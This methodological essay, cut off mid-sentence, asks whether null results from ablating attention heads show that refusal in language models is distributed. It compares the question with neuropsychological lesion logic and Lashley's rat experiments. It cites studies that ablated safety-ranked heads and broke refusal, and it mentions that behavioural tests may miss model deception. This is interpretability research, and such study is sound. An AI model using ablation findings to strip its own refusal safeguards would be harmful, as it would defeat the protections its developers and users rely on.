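# Whether Null Ablation Results Show That Safety Is Distributed in Language Models: What Lesion Studies Suggest

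## Lesions, ablations and refusal: the background

Large language models decline many harmful requests because their developers trained them to. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, want to know which parts of a model produce this refusal. They often use ablation, which means replacing the output of one part with an uninformative value while the model runs and checking whether the behaviour changes. These parts are often attention heads, small units that carry information from one position in the text to another. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has hundreds or thousands of them.

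Sometimes ablation does not change the behaviour. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, zeroed up to 20 of the attention heads they had ranked as most important for safety in each of three models. At most one refusal per model turned into compliance, and they concluded that safety is not localised in those heads as removable components. This result could easily be taken to show that safety is distributed, meaning that many components each contribute a part of it. The American psychologist Karl Lashley made a well-known inference of this kind when he concluded from brain lesions in rats that memory is spread through the cortex.

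Researchers infer what a part of the brain does by studying the effects of a lesion, which is damage to that part or temporary silencing of it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe targeted ablation as the counterpart of this method in artificial networks. Both methods appeal to researchers for the same reason. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) points out that brain scans show which regions are active during a task, while lesions show which regions the task requires. This advantage applies when the lesion or ablation makes something fail. If the measured behaviour does not detectably change, the result is null, and it is much less clear what conclusion it supports.

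### How a transformer layer works

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through the layers of the model. Each layer has two stages: a set of attention heads working in parallel, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block that transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither stage overwrites the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, one layer does this:

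stream after the layer = stream before the layer + outputs of all the heads + output of the MLP

Applying the rule from the first layer to the last makes the final stream the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of every head and MLP.

A head computes a "value" vector for each position it can draw on, mixes these vectors using weights that depend on how well the positions match, and projects the mixture back into the stream at the position being updated. If a user asks how to open the lock on a neighbour's door, heads have to move the information that the door is a neighbour's to the position where the model starts its answer. An MLP then works within each position on what the heads have moved there. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a head moves "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", and an MLP combines the two into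 the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge.

Because the residual stream is a sum, ablating a head removes one term and leaves the outputs of the other heads in that layer unchanged. In LLaMA-3-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, that is one of 1,024 heads. But that layer's MLP and all later layers take the altered stream as input, so their outputs can change, which can increase the effect of the ablation or partly offset it. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons delete information that earlier layers wrote. Ablating a head may therefore remove information that a later component would have erased anyway.

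### How developers train refusal and how researchers score it

A model trained only to be helpful tends to help with harmful requests too. Developers therefore add further training, commonly either fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the model. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes both as standard. For example, the small training set in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) pairs 80 harmful requests with eight short refusals, used in rotation, and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The training adjusts weights in both the attention heads and the MLPs, so nothing in such a recipe confines refusal to the heads.

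The training method can also affect where a model computes refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained each of three models, with eight to nine billion parameters, in three ways: on example answers, on chains of reasoning that justify the safety decision, and on preferences between answers. They found that the training method changed how the models computed refusal, and that training on reasoning chains produced a distinct kind of computation in all three models. A null result in one model is therefore weak evidence about a model trained differently.

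Researchers need a way to count refusals before they can say that refusal survived an ablation. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three: a search for stock phrases such as "I cannot", a small classifier trained for the purpose, and a general language model that acts as a judge. The phrase search takes little compute, and it can err in both directions. Some answers open with a disclaimer and then supply what the user asked for. Such an answer is compliance under the judge's written criteria in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), but a phrase search may well count it as a refusal, and an ablation that broke refusal would then look like a null result. The opposite error occurred in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), where the phrase count fell to zero after an ablation at the very start of the model, but the researchers found gibberish when they read the answers.

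Judge models handle such cases better, though they need rules for borderline answers. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses a judge with a category for partial refusal, which counts as half a refusal. The judge's labels differed from a human annotator's only twice, both times over whether a refusal was partial or full.

Refusal is only one part of safety. A model that declined every harmful request on a test could still deceive its users, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, name deception among the failures that tests of outward behaviour may miss. Safety training also produces false refusals, in which a model turns down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. An author who concludes that safety is distributed because a model still refuses after an ablation therefore assumes, without support, that the experiment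 measured safety and that the result shows where safety is located.

### What an ablation puts in place of a head

Ablating an attention head means replacing its output, because later layers will read some value from it whatever the researcher does. The choice of replacement affects what the experiment tests. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which a head adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the input. To extend the example, suppose the head adds 103 when a request is harmful and 97 when it is harmless, the average over a balanced set of requests is 100, and the model is processing a harmful request. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the three usual replacements, which would work out as follows.

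- Zero ablation replaces the output with zero. The head adds 0 instead of 103, and later layers lose both the sign of harm and the constant 100 that they have always received.
- Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of inputs. The head adds 100, and only the sign of harm disappears.
- Resample ablation replaces the output with the one the head gave on another input, drawn at random. If that input was a request for a soup recipe, the head adds 97, and later layers receive a false sign that the request is harmless.

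Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of the information the head carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which can give later layers false information or put them in a state that never arose in training. To minimize spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least, a method they call optimal ablation. They tested it on GPT-2-small, an early model, with a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. By this measure, most of the importance recorded by the usual methods was spoofing. The choice of replacement sometimes matters less. When *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed the components its method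 had marked as necessary for a prediction, results under the three replacements differed by at most seven percentage points.

Spoofing mostly threatens positive results, since it makes a component look more important than it is. Null results can mislead for a different reason, which is the choice of inputs behind the average. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across those inputs and preserve what stays constant. If a researcher averages over harmful requests alone, the mean in the example is 103. The "ablated" head still signals harm and the model still refuses, so the null result is uninformative. Zero ablation avoids this problem, which favours null results obtained with it, even though zero is, in the words of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), "an arbitrary value to the model". *Thinking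 Sparks!* (2025) used zero ablation partly for a related reason, which was that mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another in preliminary trials.

### Four meanings of "distributed"

Even a clean null result leaves open what "distributed" means, since the word is used for at least four different claims. A toy model helps to tell them apart. Suppose that each component adds some amount of a refusal signal to the residual stream, and that the model refuses whenever the total is above 10.

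The first claim is that many heads each contribute a little. Suppose 200 heads each add 0.1, for a total of 20. Zeroing 20 of them leaves 18, and the model still refuses. It would stop refusing only after losing about half of the heads, and it would hardly matter which ones. Most people picture this when they hear that safety is spread through a network, and it is the claim closest to Lashley's.

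Alternatively, a few heads back each other up. Two heads add 12 each, or one adds 12 and the other does so only when the first is ablated. Ablating either head alone does not affect refusal, but ablating both eliminates it. Refusal is then localised, in the sense that it depends on a few components that a researcher could identify, and the null result arose because the ablation missed one of them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a similar result in mice. Activity that prepares a movement recovered quickly after experimenters silenced one side of a motor area, but did not recover in time when they silenced both.

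Refusal may also lie in components that nobody tested. If a single MLP adds 15, a researcher can zero a long list of heads and see no effect. Some heads must still carry information about the request to the position where the answer begins, but these may be general-purpose heads that a search for "safety heads" would miss. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that ablating each of the 336 heads of a small model in turn never reduced refusal, and acknowledges that the MLPs were not tested. The untested component could also be another head, since a list of 20 covers about 2% of the heads in LLaMA-3-8B.

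The last claim is that refusal is a pattern across components. The toy model does not fit this claim, because no component adds a separate share. A head's output affects refusal only in combination with the outputs of other components, and the same numbers also help represent other things. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that ordinary interventions, which replace a component's whole output, cannot isolate a quantity spread over overlapping sets of activations. Losing a few components would weaken such a pattern without destroying it. As Millière and Buckner describe, early researchers disabled units at random and found that a damaged network's performance usually declines gradually. A single edit aimed at the pattern itself could still eliminate refusal.

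Which of these claims is true matters to anyone who wants to protect or monitor refusal. Someone could watch two heads that back each other up, but would have no short list to watch if 200 heads each contributed a little. Under all four claims, a model would go on refusing after losing a few highly ranked heads, so seeing this happen doesn't show which claim is right. This resilience is not limited to safety either. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts that when researchers removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time in 2019, most of the removals made little difference to its performance on ordinary language tasks.

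Researchers nonetheless often treat a null result as support for the first claim, or shift between several claims. Srivastava and Panda explain their result by saying that other heads, MLPs and residual connections together carry enough of the signal for refusal to continue. This explanation fits many small contributions, a backup, or a function that sits mainly in the MLPs, and zeroing 20 heads does not show which is the case.

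## What a lesion without a deficit can and cannot show

Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, have argued about null results for much longer than interpretability researchers have. Their reasoning starts from cases where damage does cause a deficit. After surgeons removed part of the temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus, from a patient known as H.M., he had severe difficulty forming new memories. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) recount in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* that researchers inferred from this that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring new memories.

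This inference assumes that H.M. could form memories normally before the operation, that the operation damaged nothing else that memory needs, and that the rest of his brain kept working as before. Any of these assumptions can be false. Genon and colleagues note that lesion studies cannot rule out impairments that predate the lesion. Strokes also tend to damage the same groups of regions together. *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (Mah, Husain and colleagues, 2014) shows that, as a result, the standard method of testing each small volume of brain separately places functions in the wrong location. But when a patient has lost an ability, researchers at least have a deficit to explain, and the lesion is the obvious candidate for its cause.

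In *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, Seghier and Price (2023) set out the logic of lesion-symptom rules in symbols. The rule "L → S" means that a patient with lesion L will have symptom S. It is equivalent to "no S → no L", which means that a patient without the symptom cannot have the lesion. A patient who has the lesion but not the symptom therefore refutes the rule. Strictly, such a null result shows only that losing this region is not enough, by itself, to cause this symptom in this patient at this time.

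### Necessary on its own, or only involved

A component is necessary on its own if removing it alone abolishes the behaviour. It is involved if its output contributes to the behaviour in the intact system. A null result is evidence against the component being necessary on its own, but the component may still be involved, because the remaining parts may be able to produce the behaviour without its contribution or replace that contribution.

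*From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives an example from research on the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Several studies had argued that animals can retrieve memories without it. Researchers who planned experiments based only on those studies could have missed that activity in the dentate gyrus is sufficient to trigger retrieval. The paper recommends a narrower reading of such results, that the region is dispensable under the conditions of the experiment but may still matter under others.

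According to Genon and colleagues, researchers long treated lesions as the best test of whether a region is necessary for a function and brain scans as the best test of which regions are sufficient, and they hoped to combine the two. They then had to accept that different neural systems can produce the same behaviour, in which case "there may be no necessary and sufficient brain area" for a given function.

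The neurobiologist Paul Grobstein took a stricter view in 1990, which Seghier and Price discuss at length. Lashley had observed that deficits after brain lesions often disappear when the experimenter changes the input or the context, or even adds another lesion. If a second lesion can restore a behaviour, the first must have suppressed it without destroying the circuitry for it. Grobstein concluded that lesions can prove that a circuit is adequate to support a behaviour, but not that it is necessary.

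Seghier and Price think he is right when a lesion's effect varies with time, context or the individual, but that researchers can sometimes establish necessity when the effect is stable. They also ask whether a region still counts as necessary if the patient recovers once other circuits have adapted. They prefer to call such a region "critical", meaning that its loss affects processing and may cause symptoms at some point.

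Grobstein's argument was about deficits, but it also shows what a null result proves. If a researcher zeroes 20 of a model's 1,024 heads and the model still refuses a set of requests, the other 1,004 heads and the MLPs are together sufficient to produce those refusals. The result does not show how many of the 1,004 heads the model was using, or what the 20 were doing before they were zeroed.

### Whether the rest goes on working as before

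In the 1980s the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza set out what researchers must assume to learn about normal minds from damaged brains. *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* (Fischer-Baum and Campana, 2017) reviews his assumptions. The one specific to lesion research is transparency, which Max Coltheart later called subtractivity. This is the assumption that a patient's cognitive system is the normal system with a local modification, so the undamaged parts carry on as before. Under this assumption, damage can impair or delete a box or an arrow in a diagram of the mind, but it cannot add one.

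Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, criticised what she called the locality assumption, a closely related idea that undamaged components continue to function as they did before the damage. This would follow if each component worked independently of what the others compute. Farah argued that the assumption is probably false in general, and that human information processing is graded, distributed and interactive. She reexamined selective impairments in knowledge of living things, disengaging visual attention, and overt face recognition. In all three cases, she argued, dropping the assumption led to more plausible conclusions about the normal mind. For example, her model divides knowledge into visual and functional information, with no separate store for living things, so damage to visual knowledge could produce a deficit that looks like the loss of a category.

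Other researchers mostly accepted the criticism but disputed what followed from it. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, said that Farah's treatment was not rigorous enough for anyone to evaluate her claims. Crusio (1997), in *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption*, supported her with anatomical evidence. The hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex are connected in both directions and influence each other's state, so researchers cannot assume that one works normally after damage to the other. But he complained that Farah proposed no research strategy that avoids the locality assumption. He suggested correlating natural differences between healthy brains with differences in behaviour, which involves no damage.

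The reply that bears most directly on null ablations is *local representations without the locality assumption* (1994). It argues that researchers can reject the locality assumption without accepting that the brain uses distributed representations, and that many neuropsychologists had already done so. Whether the remaining parts react to damage is a separate question from whether a function is spread over many parts. If one attention head takes over when another is lost, the locality assumption is false, but the function depends on only two heads.

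Fischer-Baum and Campana defend Caramazza's assumption against the evidence that brains reorganise after a stroke. They argue that a change in which regions are active does not show that the patient now performs the task by a new kind of process. But they concede that reorganisation makes it harder to find where a function is located. Suppose that region X alone performs a function, and that after damage to X a neighbouring region takes over the function while still doing its own work equally well. Patients without X can still do the task, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that X was not the only region involved before the damage. Someone who infers from a null ablation that refusal was distributed in the intact model risks the same error.

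Zeroing a head in a transformer satisfies something like Caramazza's assumption by construction. It is a hard intervention as Geiger and colleagues define the term, since it fixes chosen variables at constant values and leaves the rules that determine all the other variables unchanged. The weights of every other component stay the same, so the ablation adds no box or arrow. Farah's locality assumption can still fail, because later layers respond to the altered residual stream and may even make up for the lost head, which researchers call self-repair.

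### Redundancy and degeneracy

Redundancy means that several components do the same job at the same time. Degeneracy means that structurally different routes can each produce the same behaviour. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, explain the difference with the example of lifting a cup. The ability is degenerate because a person can use either the left hand or the right, so it survives an injury to either one. Using both hands when one would do is redundant.

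They also give a mathematical definition of degeneracy, as uncertainty about which cause produced a known outcome. If an observer knows only that someone lifted a cup, and the two hands are equally likely, the uncertainty (entropy) is

−½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit

If the person always uses the right hand, it is 0 bits. Their measure of redundancy is the amount of belief updating needed to explain the outcome. This is more technical than the everyday meaning of redundancy, spare capacity, which is what matters for lesions.

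Redundancy and degeneracy can both produce false negatives, meaning null results for components that do contribute. With redundancy, the surviving component was already doing the job when the damage occurred, so nothing else has to change and the locality assumption can hold. With degeneracy, the alternative route may have been idle, in which case the system has to switch to it. Genon and colleagues describe an example from human memory. People can recall a pair of items either as a single unit or as two linked items, and the second strategy is more likely to recruit the hippocampus. A study could therefore detect or miss the hippocampus's role, depending on how its participants remembered the pairs.

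When either of two regions can support a function, the symptom appears only if both are damaged. Seghier and Price write this rule as (Lx AND Ly) → S. Sajid and colleagues call the effect of such a double lesion superadditive, because it exceeds the combined effects of the single lesions. Two attention heads that back each other up would be the extreme case of superadditivity.

Part of this literature uses "distributed" in a different sense. Seghier and Price use "distributed neural systems" for sets of regions that a function needs jointly, so that damage to any one of them could cause the symptom: (Lx OR Ly) → S. This produces false negatives when researchers compare groups of patients, because some patients with the symptom have damage to X and an intact Y, others have the reverse, and neither region then predicts the symptom reliably. *How distributed processing produces false negatives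 in voxel-based lesion-deficit analyses* (Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues, 2018) examines this problem. Within a single system, however, this kind of distribution makes a null result less likely. If refusal needed every one of 100 heads, removing 20 of them would break it, so a null result would count against the claim that refusal is distributed in this sense.

### Which problems carry over from patients to models

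According to Seghier and Price, ten constraints, including degeneracy and distributed systems, weaken causal conclusions from lesions. The first five in the table are neurobiological and the rest are methodological. Seghier and Price were thinking mainly of stroke patients, and the last column extends their list to transformers.

| Constraint | In patients | In a transformer with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
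| Spatial dependency | Damage follows blood vessels, so incidental damage accompanies the damage that matters | Absent, since researchers can ablate any head separately |
| Distributed systems | Damage to different regions can cause the same symptom | Possible |
| Time dependency | Lesions change and patients recover | No relearning, though later layers may compensate during a run |
| Degeneracy | Different sets of regions can support the same ability | Possible |
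| Variable anatomy | The same region lies in slightly different places in different brains | Absent within one model; a head's number means nothing in a separately trained model |
| Inaccurate lesion definition | Scans misclassify some tissue as damaged or intact | Absent, since researchers know exactly what they replaced |
| Dysfunction outside the lesion | Intact tissue works badly because of its connections to the lesion | Possible, if the replacement value disturbs later layers |
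| Complex symptoms | Results depend on how researchers define and grade the symptom | Present, since researchers score refusal in several ways |
| Context dependency | Age, motivation and therapy alter the effect | Possible, for example through the wording of a request |
| Shared functions | One lesion can impair many tasks | Possible, if a head serves many behaviours |

Ablation removes or reduces several of these problems. Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers can measure and manipulate the parts of a neural network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain. But ablation improves on lesion studies more when it breaks a behaviour than when it has no effect. Exact control of the lesion eliminates spatial dependency, which Seghier and Price link to false positives. They attribute false negatives to degeneracy, and removing one head, however precisely, will not reveal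 a second that can replace it.

A null result in one system may not hold in another. Crusio cites studies in which lesions of the septal area had very different effects on the behaviour of mice, depending on the inbred strain.

Because of these constraints, Seghier and Price recommend replacing "L always causes S" with the weaker claim that L makes S more probable, or p(S|L) > p(S|not L). They illustrate this with three hypothetical patients who have similar damage to a frontal region involved in speech. Two have the deficit at the first test, and only one has it at the second. One patient without a deficit refutes the claim that the lesion always causes it, but barely weakens the claim that the lesion makes it more probable.

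### Three networks with the same null result

A more detailed version of the toy model of refusal shows how a researcher could distinguish between many small contributions, a backup and an untested component. Suppose the model has 1,024 heads and refuses a request when the request's refusal score is at least 10, and a typical harmful request scores 20.

- In network A, 100 heads add 0.2 each.
- In network B, either of two heads can supply all 20. One of them does so, and the other contributes only if the first is missing.
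- In network C, one head supplies all 20, and it is not among those the researcher tests.

The researcher ablates 20 heads. In A, all 20 are contributors, and the score falls from 20 to 16. In B, they include the active head of the pair, but its partner takes over and the score stays at 20. In C, they contribute nothing, and the score also stays at 20. All three networks still refuse, so a researcher who records only refusals gets the same null result for all three, even though the ablated heads had been supplying 20% of the score in A, all of it in B and none in C.

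To distinguish the networks further, the researcher keeps the original 20 heads ablated and also ablates each of the remaining 1,004, one at a time. In A, the score never drops below 15.8, and the model always refuses. In B and C, ablating one particular head brings the score to zero. To tell B from C, the researcher restores all the other heads and ablates only that one. Network B refuses again, because the other member of the pair is back, while network C complies.

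| Ablation | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, refuses | 20, refuses | 20, refuses |
| The original 20 heads | 16, refuses | 20, refuses | 20, refuses |
| The original 20 plus the most damaging other head | 15.8, refuses | 0, complies | 0, complies |
| That other head alone | 19.8, refuses | 20, refuses | 0, complies |

The search works for B only because the original 20 heads included one of the pair. If they had included neither, the researcher would have needed to test pairs from the other 1,004 heads, and there are 503,506 such pairs. Larger groups of backups are even harder to find. If any of three heads could supply the full score, and the original 20 included only one of them, the search would find no decisive head and B would look like A.

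Random ablation is another test, because refusal in network A depends on how many contributing heads it loses, while refusal in the other two depends on which heads they lose. If the researcher ablates 300 of the 1,024 heads at random, A loses about 29 contributors and almost certainly still refuses, since it would have to lose 51 before it complied. C loses its one important head in 29% of these draws, and B loses both of its important heads in about 9%. In a real model, though, ablating that many heads might well produce gibberish instead of compliance.

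### How far a null result favours "distributed"

A result that fits several hypotheses can still favour some of them over others. The usual way to measure this is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result was under each of two hypotheses:

odds after the result = odds before × p(null | distributed) / p(null | rival)

A null result is certain in networks A, B and C. The likelihood ratio between any two of them is therefore 1, so the result should not change anyone's relative confidence in them.

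The null result does count heavily against a fourth network, D, in which one of the 20 ablated heads supplied the whole score and had no backup. Ablation should break refusal in D, so a null result could occur only through an error, such as a scorer that mistakes compliance for refusal. If the chance of such an error is 5%, the likelihood ratio of A to D is 1 to 0.05, or 20.

How much this evidence supports the claim that refusal is distributed depends on which alternatives the researcher considers. Someone who considers only A and D, and starts with 50% confidence in each, ends with 95% confidence in A. Given the same evidence, someone who starts with 25% confidence in each of the four networks ends with about 33% in each of A, B and C, and under 2% in D. A researcher who moves directly from "refusal is not localised in these heads" to "refusal is distributed" has treated D as the only alternative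 to A.

Searching the remaining heads distinguishes the hypotheses much better. Suppose the search finds no decisive head, and the chance of missing one is 5% if B or C is true. Confidence in A then rises from 33% to about 87%. The search result supports A because it was unlikely under B and C, whereas the original null result was not.

### Statistical power and positive controls

The probability of a null under a rival hypothesis also depends on the experiment's statistical power, which is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose that ablating the heads makes the model comply with 3% of the harmful requests it used to refuse. With 20 requests, the chance of seeing no compliance is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. With 100 requests, it is under 5%. A null therefore favours "no effect" over "a 3% effect" by less than 2 to 1 with 20 requests, and by about 21 to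 1 with 100.

More requests of the same kind would not distinguish networks A, B and C, since the ablation leaves all three above the threshold every time. With a more sensitive measure, such as the score itself, the researcher could identify A by its drop from 20 to 16. Lesion researchers face a similar choice when they describe damage. *The impact of sample size on the reproducibility of voxel-based lesion-deficit mappings* uses graded images of damage because images that mark tissue only as damaged or intact are less sensitive to subtle changes.

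Testing requests that the model only just refuses would also help distinguish A from B and C. If a request has an intact score of 11 and the heads in A still contribute equal shares, removing 20 of the 100 heads lowers the score to 8.8, and the model complies. In B and C the score stays at 11. This difference would not show up in a test that used only flagrantly harmful requests.

A null result is also weak evidence if the experiment could not have detected an effect. A positive control checks for this problem by applying the same procedure to a case with a known effect. In a lesion study, researchers could give the patients another task known to depend on the damaged region. If the patients pass that too, the lesion may have spared more tissue than the scan suggested.

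For refusal, one control is to score a version of the model from before its safety training, which would show whether the scorer recognises compliance. Another is to ablate every head in the same way, which would test whether the replacement value preserves the signal of harm, as an average over harmful requests can. If it does, the model might keep refusing even with every head ablated.

To test the ranking of heads, researchers would need a control model in which they had deliberately made refusal depend on a single known head. Twenty heads chosen at random from 1,024 would miss such a head 98% of the time, so a null would be almost no evidence about whether one existed. If the ranking put the known head in its top 20 nine times out of ten, and ablating that head reliably broke refusal, a null in a comparable model would favour A over a single head by 10 to 1. To show that the method can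 also detect a backup pair, researchers would need a second control model with such a pair built in.

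## Lashley's rats and the case for equipotentiality

Lashley's claim that memory is spread through the cortex rested on more than null results. He varied the amount and location of the cortex he removed from his rats, then counted the errors each rat made in a maze. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, he began by working with Shepherd Ivory Franz. Lashley trained the rats, Franz operated on them, and in 1917 they reported little evidence that memories have a particular location. Lashley then learned the surgery himself and ran the larger series of experiments behind his book, *Brain mechanisms and intelligence* (1929).

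### How Lashley tested memory

Much of Lashley's case rests on Maze III, which had eight blind alleys. *Mass Function and Equipotentiality* (Thomas, 1970) quotes his four-stage procedure at length.

1. A rat ran the maze once on the first day and five times a day after that, until it had made ten runs in a row without an error.
2. After ten days without training, it practised again until it reached the same standard. Its errors showed how well it remembered the maze with an intact brain.
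3. Lashley then destroyed part of its cortex.
4. Ten days later the rat practised once more, until it made ten errorless runs or had run the maze 150 times.

If a rat made more errors in the last stage than in the second, it had lost some of what it knew. Lashley reconstructed each lesion from slices of the brain and expressed its size as a percentage of the cortex. He also operated on some rats before they had seen any maze, to test how lesions affected new learning.

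The evidence that memory depends on the amount of cortex was weaker than the evidence that learning does. Lashley and Wiley, in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, list the correlations between lesion size and errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the maze with eight blind alleys, the correlation was 0.86 when rats learned it after surgery, but 0.51 when they had learned it before. For the simplest maze, which had one blind alley, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.00.

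### What Lashley concluded, and where he stopped

Lashley drew two principles from these experiments, mass action and equipotentiality. Under mass action, the size of a deficit depends on how much tissue is lost. Under equipotentiality, any part of a region can carry out the function of the whole, so it does not matter which part is lost. Lashley combined the two in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930), where he wrote that the severity of amnesia depends on how much cortex is lost and, "within wide limits", not on where the damage is.

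Thomas describes equipotentiality a little differently, as the ability of one brain area to take over the function of another that has been destroyed. On that reading, the area that takes over need not have had the function before the damage, and the principle is as much about recovery as about how the intact brain is organized.

Lashley did not apply the principles to everything a rat can do. Tizard notes in *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley* that Lashley regarded only the more complex functions as unlocalised, and that only lesions of the visual cortex disturbed a habit of telling light from dark. But this habit still followed a kind of mass action within the visual area. Lashley and Wiley give a correlation of 0.72 between the extent of damage there and the loss of the habit. The habit was therefore localised to the visual area but apparently distributed within it.

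Lashley acknowledged in the 1929 book that he had perhaps applied his findings more widely than such limited results allowed. In 1933 the primatologist Robert Yerkes warned him by letter to restrict one of his statements to the rat until researchers had studied mice better. Lashley admitted in his reply, quoted by Liggieri (2026) in *The Influence of “Background Theories”*, that he often caught himself generalising this way.

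Lashley saw two possible explanations for his results. The cells that store a habit might be "widely and uniformly scattered", or there might be no specialised cells. He preferred the second explanation, that memory is a property of the total mass of tissue, but his lesion experiments could not distinguish between the two. In the refusal example, the first explanation corresponds to many small contributions and the second to a pattern across components.

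A third explanation predates Lashley's experiments. Tizard recounts that in 1890 the physiologist Hermann Munk also held that larger lesions harm intelligence more and that intelligence is not located in any particular part of the cortex. Munk still believed in localisation, because he thought that intelligence draws on many elementary functions, each with its own place, and that a larger lesion destroys more of them. The French physiologist Pierre Flourens had earlier taken similar observations as proof that the hemispheres act as a single organ.

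### Thomas's reanalysis

Lashley reported that no rat with less than 10% of its cortex destroyed had lost a significant part of the habit, wherever the lesion was, and that serious losses were rare below 15%. Other researchers turned 15% into a rule of thumb. One of them, Rosner, endorsed it in 1953 after repeating the experiment, but his smallest lesion destroyed 17.9% of the cortex, so his experiment could not test the rule.

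Thomas went back to Lashley's tables and brain diagrams for Maze III. He divided the rats with lesions under 15% by lesion size, and divided the largest of these groups by lesion location as well. The parieto-occipital region, towards the back of the cortex, turned out to be the location that mattered. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if surgery had no effect.

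| Cortex removed | Rats | Place of the damage | Errors after surgery compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5–4.9% | 5 | Parieto-occipital | No significant difference |
| 6.1–8.7% | 5 | Mainly elsewhere | Fewer (p = .004) |
| 9.7–11.0% | 5 | Entirely parieto-occipital | More (p = .008) |
| 11.6–14.9% | 5 | Parieto-occipital | More (p < .016) |
| 11.6–14.9% | 4 | Parietal with frontal or temporal | More (p = .014) |
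| 11.6–14.9% | 4 | Little or no parieto-occipital damage | No significant difference |

The last three rows show the effect of location. These rats all lost about the same amount of cortex, but only those with parietal damage did worse. The first and third rows show the effect of amount, since damage to the same region had no effect at under 5% but caused a deficit at about 10%. The rats in the second row improved, which Thomas attributes to the extra practice they had in the retention test before surgery.

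Some rats with much larger lesions, up to 31% of the cortex, also made few errors. Lashley's composite diagram of their lesions showed that the parietal region was largely spared. He noticed this but thought it unimportant, because the same region was spared in many rats that lost the habit. Thomas replies that this does not follow. Rats that lose the habit after damage elsewhere show that the parietal region is not the only one that matters, but it may still matter more than the others.

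The groups are small. The test that Thomas used on the four rats in the last row gives a value between 0 and 16, where 8 means no difference and only 1 or less counts as significant. Their value of 6.5 was far from significant, but a group of four can reveal only a large effect. Thomas also chose the groups after the data were collected, though three earlier studies had already pointed to the parieto-occipital region.

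With those reservations, the reanalysis explains how lesion location could matter without showing up in Lashley's overall results. A larger lesion is more likely to reach the parietal region and likely to destroy more of it. Errors would therefore rise with lesion size across all the rats even if no other part of the cortex had a role in the maze. Lashley also compared lesions in different places, using the rats that learned after surgery, but he grouped the rats by their most damaged area. Lashley and Wiley later conceded that the damage overlapped considerably between groups, which may have evened out the groups' averages.

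### A new experiment on Maze III

Thomas and Weir (1975) tested a prediction of Thomas's explanation in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*. They trained 22 rats on Maze III, following Lashley's procedure as closely as his description allowed. They then removed parietal cortex from six rats, medial frontal cortex (on the inner surface of the hemispheres) from six, and cortex at the frontal pole from five. The other five had a sham operation, in which the researchers opened the scalp but left the brain intact.

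Rats with parietal or medial frontal lesions made significantly more errors than before. Rats with frontal pole lesions made slightly fewer, as did those with the sham operation, even though the frontal pole lesions were similar in size to the parietal lesions, which covered about 5% to 10% of the cortex. This is better evidence against equipotentiality than the reanalysis, because Thomas and Weir chose the lesion sites in advance.

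Medial frontal damage had a similar effect, so the result does not show that the habit is stored in the parietal cortex. Lashley could hardly have detected the medial frontal region's role, because he left the medial surfaces out when he calculated the percentage of cortex destroyed. The deficits were small compared with those of Lashley's rats that had lost more than 15% of the cortex, so the amount of damage still mattered.

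### Learning in 127 rats with lesions

Lashley returned to the question with a larger sample. He and Wiley trained 127 rats with lesions and 60 normal rats, nearly all of them in the same maze with eight blind alleys. Of the rats with lesions, 47 had not managed ten errorless runs in a row in that maze when training stopped. The average number of errors, excluding the first run, rose steadily with the size of the lesion.

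| Cortex destroyed | Average errors |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Under 10% | 53 |
| 10–19% | 143 |
| 20–29% | 293 |
| 30–39% | 449 |

They fitted a curve to these data, in which E is the number of errors and L the percentage of cortex destroyed:

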